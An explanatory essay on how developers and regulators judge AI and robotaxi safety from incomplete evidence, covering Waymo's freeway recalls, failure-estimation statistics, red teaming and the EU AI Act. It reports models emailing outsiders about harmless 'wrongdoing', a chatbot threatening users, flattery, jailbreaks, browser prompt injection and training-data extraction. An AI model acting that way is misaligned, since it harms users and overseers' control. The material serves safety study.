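Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and after one death the company would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before people started using them.

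### Waymo's good average

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, most of them after it had opened to the public. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the total would fall just short of RAND's figure. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its miles also cover many versions of the software, whereas RAND's calculation assumes the system never changes.

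The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and on city streets Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 183 instead of about 1,024. That difference is far too large to be chance. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes in a study of about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

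But the figures for human drivers leave out freeways, where Waymo began offering driverless rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to change their software.

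Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It says the encounters with construction zones involved no collisions or injuries.

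When freeway rides began, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo had therefore anticipated construction to some extent, but it seems to have missed a particular way its cars could fail. According to the recall report, the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car with the second fault could pass every cone-recognition test and still drive between cones to avoid something else.

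The average could not have revealed this, because a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures. An average can also hide actual crashes. Suppose 5 million of Waymo's 271 million miles were driven in an unusual condition where injury crashes were ten times as common as on the other miles. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

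The repair was hard to check for a similar reason. The 13 events listed in the recall report happened on only three days in the six months after the launch, or about one bad day every two months. If the new software had fixed nothing, there would still have been about a 14% chance of four months without another bad day. A summer without one would therefore have been only moderate evidence that the repair had worked.

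New software can bring new hazards too. In September 2025, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign. The resulting recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covered only software released on or after 20 August that year, so the miles driven with earlier versions could not have ruled out the fault.

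California's response fits the evidence well. The state stopped the driving that had gone wrong and let Waymo continue the street driving for which it has a good record.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. A draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its designers left them out of the specification.

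The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A junction the car has passed in tests (area 1) | A junction where the car is known to misjudge traffic (area 2) |
| **Unknown** | An untested junction it would handle well (area 4) | An untested junction where it would crash (area 3) |

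The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers list hazards, decide how much risk they will accept, and look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a missing sign, that would make the car behave dangerously. Finding one moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the developer must use statistical testing to show that the risk remaining in area 3 is low enough. The developer must then keep monitoring the cars in use, partly to check its estimate of the remaining risk.

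According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sets no limit on the number or likelihood of remaining hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a parking aid and a robotaxi need different limits, but it means two companies can both follow the standard and accept very different risks. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also criticizes the standard for basing some of its central definitions on words it never defines.

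A more serious difficulty is that area 3 may contain many rare scenarios. Suppose a car has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a dangerous event once in 100 million miles. Together they cause one every 100,000 miles. In 10 million miles of testing, the company would see about 100 events and find about 95 of the faults. If it repaired them all perfectly, the rate would fall by less than 10%. If a single fault had caused all the events, the company would have found it almost at once, and one repair would have removed the danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with many rare triggers, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company can afford, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

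### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer can estimate how much it has yet to see without knowing what is missing. The method comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing by treating kinds of bugs like species in a biological survey, some of which have not been found yet.

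Suppose a company collects 500 failures from real conversations with its chatbot and sorts them into 40 types, 15 of which appear only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the total number of failures, or 15/500 = 3%.

To see why, take one of the 500 failures at random and pretend that it came last. It would have been new only if it is the sole example of its type, and that is true of 15 of them. More exactly, a type with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

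Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the chance that, after n − 1 observations, the next one is of a type not yet seen. If one conversation in 100 goes wrong, failures of a new type would occur in about 0.03% of conversations, or 90,000 in every 300 million. The estimate does not measure how harmful those failures would be.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using its estimate of this probability to decide when software is ready for release. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the runs. A company that wants to be confident about a particular release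 should add a margin to the estimate.

The result also depends on how finely the company sorts its failures. The company has probably seen "bad medical advice" many times if that is one type, but if it counts each drug separately, many types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors into 14 human activities. Dividing these further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types, and a larger share of the recordings then fell into types with few examples. With still finer types, the share of recordings in types with fewer than five examples reached about 95%. A company should therefore choose its types before it looks at the failures, and split them where the difference would affect how it repairs the failures.

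The estimate can be far too low if the tests do not resemble real use. Suppose the company drew its 500 failures only from short conversations, but long ones account for a fifth of failures in real use. If half of the failures in long conversations are of new types, the true chance that the next failure is new is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50%, or 12.4%, about four times the estimate. Rewording test prompts can distort the estimate even more. If testers write 20 versions of each prompt and all 20 fail in the same way, no type appears only once, and the estimate drops to zero even though the testers have explored very little.

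When a program generates the tests, the result is the chance that its next test will find something new. That chance may have little to do with what users will find. Attackers are even harder to account for because they choose their inputs deliberately. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the claim to attackers with no more resources than the tester.

### Lists and diagrams for language models

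Language models have no unit of typical use comparable to a mile of ordinary driving, because people use the same model for homework, medical questions and running other software. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, notes that standard tests fail to capture real-world complexity and calls for more field tests and study of actual use.

Developers can start with lists that others have compiled. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued ways general-purpose AI can cause harm, for use as a checklist. They say that a checklist makes developers much less likely to overlook a risk, but that theirs is incomplete and nobody should treat it as complete.

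*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, can extend such a list. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for systems such as aircraft, and the draft of ISO 21448 includes guidance on using it for cars. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to each controller. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. Last, they work out what could cause each of these errors.

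For a chatbot, one control action is withdrawing a bad update. A company that relies on complaints might do this too late, since some of the people harmed never complain. An analyst could find this problem without having thought of flattery, the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update. For a robotaxi, the action might be changing lanes, and an analyst who asks when that would be dangerous would fairly quickly think of lanes closed by cones.

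*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published argument for how a developer could safely use an advanced AI model that might be working against it, and identifies causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but one worked example can't show how many hazards the method finds or how many of them matter, and it gives no probabilities. Analysts can also examine only what is in their diagram. If it contains just the company, the model and the user, they will probably overlook people the user harasses with the model's help.

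### Sending people and programs to look

In *open-ended red teaming*, people try to make a system do something harmful without working through a fixed set of tests, so they can follow up anything odd. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's team found an outdated video-processing component that let attackers into one product. This was an ordinary security flaw, and testing what the model writes would not have found it.

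Red teams are much better at finding hazards than at showing that none remain. In 2025, Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its models from giving dangerous answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and nobody found a method that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in about a week. Four of them got through every level of the test, including one who did it with a single method.

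The newer version refused fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to break, so the two results are not directly comparable. But even on its own, the first result was weaker evidence than 3,000 hours suggests, because someone who spends 20 hours on variations of one idea has not made 20 independent attempts. New people with different ideas add more than extra hours from the same team. Even a large and varied team will miss harms that take months to develop, or that only someone in a particular situation would run into.

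*Automated auditing* replaces the people with AI agents, which hold many conversations with a model, change tactics when something looks promising, and pass the results to another model to judge. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Trenton Bricken and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's agents on models with planted faults. One agent, which searched broadly, found seven of ten planted faults. Another tried to find the hidden goal that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model, and succeeded in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%.

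These figures are useful because few searches for unlisted hazards have an estimated detection probability, but they are rough. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. People also invented all of the faults, so the agents may do worse on faults that nobody would invent.

Automated auditing makes it practical to compare many models. Anthropic's tool Petri, released in October 2025, ran 111 starting instructions on 14 models. In some tests set in invented companies, models with access to email tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. People wrote the starting instructions, so the search was only partly open-ended. The model that judges the results can also overlook a harm it does not recognise, and the model under test may behave differently if it detects that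 the company is invented.

### Studying real use

A developer that studies real conversations avoids both problems, because the users are real and it doesn't have to guess what they will ask. The Good–Turing estimate also works best on these conversations, since they are a sample of actual use.

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues used software to examine 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude and describe the values Claude's answers expressed, without giving the software a list of values to look for. The software mostly found unsurprising values, such as helpfulness and professionalism. But it also labelled small groups of conversations "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic had not trained Claude to express. The researchers think most of these came from users who had got round the model's safeguards. A search for known attacks might have missed these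 conversations if the users' methods were new.

This approach still misses rare harms. If a dangerous exchange happens once in a million conversations, a sample of 700,000 has only about a 50% chance of containing one, and the software needs several similar cases to form a group. It also misses harm that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as when someone follows bad advice and never comes back. The harms it does find have already begun by the time there are conversations to study. Usually only the developer can search those conversations, so outsiders have to trust its choice of what to count and publish.

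### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders have found some flaws that developers had missed. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. A company is unlikely to include that request in its planned tests, but some of its millions of users will try even stranger ones.

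In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that AI developers handle flaws that outsiders find poorly. Researchers may not know where to send a report, and a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that led to it. A flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too, yet nobody is responsible for telling them. Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared centre to pass reports on to the companies affected. Software security already works much like this. Their evidence consists of examples, which show that outsiders can find important flaws but not what share of flaws would be reported under a better system.

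Reports from outsiders, like injury reports for medical devices, work best when the fault is easy to see. A passenger told CBS News that his robotaxi had sped up in a construction zone in May with police lights ahead (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Video of the car trying to pass the highway patrol in November spread widely online. Such reports work less well for faults that are harder for a user to see, such as a slightly wrong answer about a drug.

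Companies also reasonably worry that attackers will read about flaws before the companies can repair them. A fixed delay before publication addresses much of this concern. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the repeated-word flaw and waited 90 days before publishing.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm from hazards these searches miss by first releasing the system to a few users. In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a version of Claude that could operate their web browsers. The main danger it had listed was that a web page might contain hidden instructions, for example to delete the user's emails. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, such attacks worked in 23.6% of its tests without its new protections and 11.2% with them. Anthropic started with a small group partly because its own tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing,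 and real users might reveal kinds of attack it had not thought of.

Anthropic knowingly accepted an 11.2% attack success rate, which was defensible in a trial with 1,000 volunteers who had been told of the risk. It is less clear how much such a trial could reveal. If an unlisted failure affects one user in 10,000 each month, there is about a 10% chance that it affects anyone in a group of 1,000 in the first month. With 100,000 users, the company should expect ten cases, though it would still have to notice them and see that they were related. Attackers also have little reason to design a web page for 1,000 people, so a small trial may be safe because of its size.

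Each stage also has to last long enough for rare hazards to appear. Waymo's recall report dates the first entry into a freeway construction zone to 11 April, five months after the company began offering freeway rides, so a trial of two or three months could have ended without one. In August 2026, a month after freeway rides resumed, Waymo expanded its service area in California, and the next entries that the state cited came in November. Before the repair, days with such entries had come about once every two months, so even if the repair had done nothing, there was about a 60% chance of a month without one.

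## The EU AI Act and the dispute over who must supply the evidence

Anthropic decided for itself how many people would try its browser tool first, and OpenAI decided for itself how to check its April 2025 update. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some developers to look for harms before they sell their systems, but legislators have postponed most of these requirements. In the United States, federal officials have restricted AI models under criteria they have not published. Researchers disagree about how much evidence of harm a government should have before it regulates AI.

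### What a provider must do before selling

The Act's most detailed duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, policing or handling asylum claims. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, has to produce the evidence.

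*Article 9* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a provider to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible, and test the system before selling it. After the sale, it must monitor the system and use the data to look for other risks. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

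Under Article 9, the provider must choose its measures and thresholds before it tests, which stops it from picking a threshold that its system has already met. But the article sets no threshold itself, and it doesn't require a test to have any minimum chance of detecting a harm. If hiring software shortlists 50% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, a test with 100 of each has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 1,000 of each, the chance is over 99%. A company could run either test and report that it had checked for bias.

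### Where an unmeasured harm can still pass

Under the Act, a provider cannot excuse itself by saying that it never thought of a risk that a competent company would have foreseen. Similarly, the police in the Bridges case could not meet their equality duty by pointing to a lack of evidence. But if nobody could reasonably have foreseen a hazard, the provider may sell the system and has to deal with the hazard only once monitoring reveals it.

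Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users information. If every large employer in a city bought the same hiring software, an applicant it wrongly rejected might be unable to get a job at any of them. The provider could argue that Article 9 does not cover this harm because it results from customers' choices.

For the listed high-risk purposes other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit, the provider then checks its own compliance. *Article 43* of the AI Act requires an outside assessment of some biometric systems, including facial recognition, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. A company that wants to sell its system has a reason to choose a weak test, although it knows the system better than an inspector would and authorities can fine it for breaking the rules.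 The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the purposes that providers now assess themselves, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by judging that its system is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human decision. Systems that profile people do not qualify.

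A program that translates asylum seekers' documents for an official might qualify as preparation. If it gets a date wrong, the official may conclude that a truthful applicant is lying. The provider could check for such errors by testing the program on a few hundred documents, but the Act no longer requires that test once the provider decides that the program poses no significant risk. A provider may therefore find it easier to claim the exemption if it has never looked for errors than if it has found them.

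Exempting some systems makes sense because most programs that sort files do little harm and testing them all would waste money. But outsiders need to be able to check the provider's reasoning. The provider must write down its assessment and show it to the authorities if they ask. Originally, it also had to put a short summary of its grounds in an EU database, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*. Legislators have since deleted that requirement, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows. The provider must still register the system and name the condition it relies on, so a reader of the database could learn that the translator does "preparatory" work but not why its maker thinks mistakes would be harmless.

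The same set of amendments made testing for bias easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check for bias in systems that are not high-risk, if they follow strict safeguards. This weakens the excuse that privacy law makes such checks impossible, but the Omnibus does not require companies to carry them out.

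### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The large models behind chatbots and other systems have many uses, so the Act has separate rules for these *general-purpose* models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

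Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks, using research, information about similar models, and reports of incidents and near misses. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen. Some of their tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The Code therefore requires more than Article 9 does on hazards that nobody has yet identified.

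The Code is more lenient towards a model that resembles one already considered safe. For a given risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it foresees no materially different way for harm to happen, the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and no known differences should increase the risk. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

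This resembles the FDA's clearance of medical devices by comparison with older ones, and has some of the same weaknesses. The older model must normally have been through the Code's full assessment, which should prevent a long chain of models, each slightly worse than the last. But a model released before the Code came out can also serve as the comparison, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The condition about "known" differences is also easiest to meet when the developer hasn't looked for any.

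The benchmark condition should limit the exception mostly to smaller and cheaper models, because a new frontier model will usually score higher than its predecessors. The condition is a weaker safeguard against the risk of manipulation, because a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable, as GPT-4o did.

Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act if the Commission finds the Code adequate, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

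### What applies in December 2026

The table combines dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Omnibus. The date from which the Commission can fine model developers comes from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
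| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems with listed purposes, such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
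| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

A company in the EU can therefore still sell hiring software without doing any of the testing in Article 9, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, continue to apply.

The European Union said the delay was mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were ready. Unfinished standards do make it hard for companies to comply, but the postponement also covers duties that hardly depend on standards, such as keeping a record of which risks the provider has tested for. Legislators could have kept that duty on schedule and postponed the rest.

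The delay will matter long after 2027, because a system already on the market by the deadline has to meet the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. If a hiring system first goes on sale in November 2027, its provider could keep selling new copies for ten years without meeting those rules. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The old American law on chemicals was similarly lenient toward substances already in use.

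Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the Omnibus gave more time without fixing this.

### An unpublished framework in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing system. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

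Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after promising to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

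Amazon researchers had reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it do hacking tasks. That was good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but not that the model gave attackers much additional help. Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. The government may have had better evidence than it published. It could also defend a short shutdown on weak evidence, since it could reverse the order if the danger turned out to be small. But it never explained what a model would have to do to be shut off, so other developers could not learn what to test for.

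OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restriction lasted two weeks. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Conner pointed out that by mid-October it was still unclear even which models the framework covered.

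This secrecy makes the government's approval hard to interpret. How strongly a pass indicates safety depends on what share of dangerous models the review catches. People outside the government don't know that share, and they can't tell whether officials found a danger and accepted it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for reviewing models before release, but argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep its methods classified. Export rules on encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits on key length. Published thresholds would tell developers when to expect a review, but outsiders could know how much a pass is worth only if the government also published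 an estimate of how many dangerous models its tests miss.

### Should governments wait for evidence?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models, saying regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. That was true but offered little reassurance, because OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published that year, could have detected only very large effects on people's ability to plan a biological attack.

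*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies control much of the information about their own systems. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court.

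Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting AI systems can reward companies that don't test. For example, if a system has a 10% chance of being harmful, a test that catches 95% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag it 14% of the time. If a flag leads to restrictions that cost the company $50 million, testing costs it $7 million on average, plus the price of the test. A company that doesn't test avoids both costs, at least until somebody sues. To reverse this incentive, a regulator has to make selling an untested system cost more than testing it.

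Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

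Casper and colleagues criticize, among other works, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They call its proposals too vague to act on and complain that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

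"Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (*Science*, 2025), a later article by Bommasani and a larger group, is more specific. It argues that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. The group wants governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues want much the same. California moved in this direction in September 2025, when Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

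The harder disagreement is over severe risks that researchers may not be able to measure in time. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this an *evidence dilemma* in 2025. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm.

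More disclosure eases the dilemma but does not remove it. A government that knows which tests a developer ran must still decide what to do when those tests couldn't have detected the harm. The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose have a similar weakness. A developer could meet a duty to report a risk assessment by running a test that had a 5% chance of detecting the harm, unless the rules also required the developer to report how much harm the test could have missed.

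### The case against strict precaution

Casper and colleagues do not ask for a strict precautionary rule, under which nobody could sell an AI system until its maker had shown it was safe. There are good arguments against such a rule.

One objection to delaying a system's release is that people lose its benefits while they wait, as they would with a sepsis alarm that worked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle rules out every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that limiting the release of American models could help Chinese competitors. If users switched to a foreign model that nobody had reviewed, the restriction would not make them safer. The objection to delay is weaker for a short review than for a long one.

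Strict rules also favour large companies. If the required assessment costs €200,000, it takes 40% of the revenue from a product that earns €500,000, but only 0.4% from one that earns €50 million. The Omnibus reduces paperwork for small and medium-sized companies by offering simpler forms and less demanding quality management. It does much less to reduce the cost of testing, because a small company needs as many test cases as a large one to detect the same bias. Public test data or subsidies for independent tests would help without lowering the standard of evidence.

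Some harms are also impossible to measure before people use a system. A developer could never release a chatbot if it first had to rule out emotional dependence and rare mental health crises.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. They are right that the estimates deserve little trust. But a government that does nothing because it lacks a reliable estimate is in effect treating the risk as small enough to accept, and it has no reliable estimate to support that judgment either.

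### Approval with an end date

A regulator could approve a system for a limited time while somebody tests it, instead of approving it permanently or banning it. Suppose a system brings €10 million of benefits a year, would stay in use for five years, and has a 10% chance of being harmful. A strong test takes a year. The table shows the average net benefit over the five years if a harmful system does €60 million or €120 million of damage a year.

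| Policy | Damage of €60 million a year | Damage of €120 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release it permanently without a test | €20 million | −€10 million |
| Test for a year, then release it if it passes | €33 million | €32 million |
| Release it for a year during the test, then continue if it passes | €37 million | €30 million |

Temporary approval is the best policy when the possible damage is moderate, but waiting is better once the yearly damage exceeds ten times the yearly benefit. Both are much better than permanent release without a test, which suggests that making sure somebody runs the test matters more than exactly when the sale begins. Temporary approval is unsuitable for harm that nobody could undo, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, because most of the damage could happen in the first year.

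The calculation depends on the test finishing on time and the regulator acting on a bad result. Drug regulation shows that this is not guaranteed. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete a further trial. The trial's results, published in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. An approval that expires automatically works better because the company must supply evidence to keep selling, and the regulator doesn't have to fight to stop sales. The EU's conditional approvals for medicines, for example, last a year and then need renewing.

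The AI Act has no general equivalent for high-risk systems. It requires each EU country to have at least one *regulatory sandbox* by August 2027, in which companies can develop and test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities, sometimes with real users. But this happens before the system goes on sale, and the Act sets no deadline for providers to show that a system already on the market does no harm.

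### Duties to investigate

Governments can also let a system stay on sale indefinitely but require its developer to keep looking for harm. The AI Act does this through post-market monitoring, though the duty for high-risk systems will not apply in practice until they come under the postponed rules. The Omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans, and the Commission will publish a voluntary one by September 2027. Companies can therefore fit their monitoring to their products, but outsiders will find it harder to compare companies' results.

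A duty to report incidents produces evidence only about harms that somebody notices. LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants American developers to be required to report incidents and somebody to have the power to investigate the serious ones. That power is important because investigators can look for related cases that nobody reported. After one complaint about a hiring system, they could test the system on thousands of applications to find out whether the complaint was a fluke.

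The European Commission's AI Office now has such powers over some systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give it access to a system, inspect the company's premises and appoint outside experts. The Office could use these powers to run a test that the developer had avoided, but like America's chemicals regulator, it needs enough specialists to do so. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to give the Office adequate staff and money but does not specify how much.

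## How common the practice is, and what the cases share

The EU's AI Office could choose its inspections better if it knew how often companies treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. The available surveys do not measure this. Most show only what developers publish, and a developer may have measured a harm without reporting it. Even if nobody measured the harm, the people who cleared the system may have known that and accepted the risk. Their reasoning was mistaken only if they took the missing measurement as a sign that the system was safe.

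To find out how common that mistake is, researchers would have to sample decisions regardless of how they turned out, such as every AI purchase by a group of hospitals in one year. For each purchase, they would check whether any test could have shown the harm and what reason the hospital recorded at the time. Researchers could also run an experiment in which two groups of buyers consider the same product. One group would read that nobody had tested it for bias, and the other that a large test had found none. Both would then estimate how likely the product was to be biased. If their answers were the same, they would be ignoring the difference between no test and a good one. The survey in which fewer than 20% of physicians read a non-significant result correctly came close to this experiment, but it was about drug trials.

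### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It covered seven kinds of impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. For each impact, a report scored 0 if it didn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

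Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64. The developers' average probably includes some of their later reports, because release reports alone average about 0.56. Only 8% of release reports included any information on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

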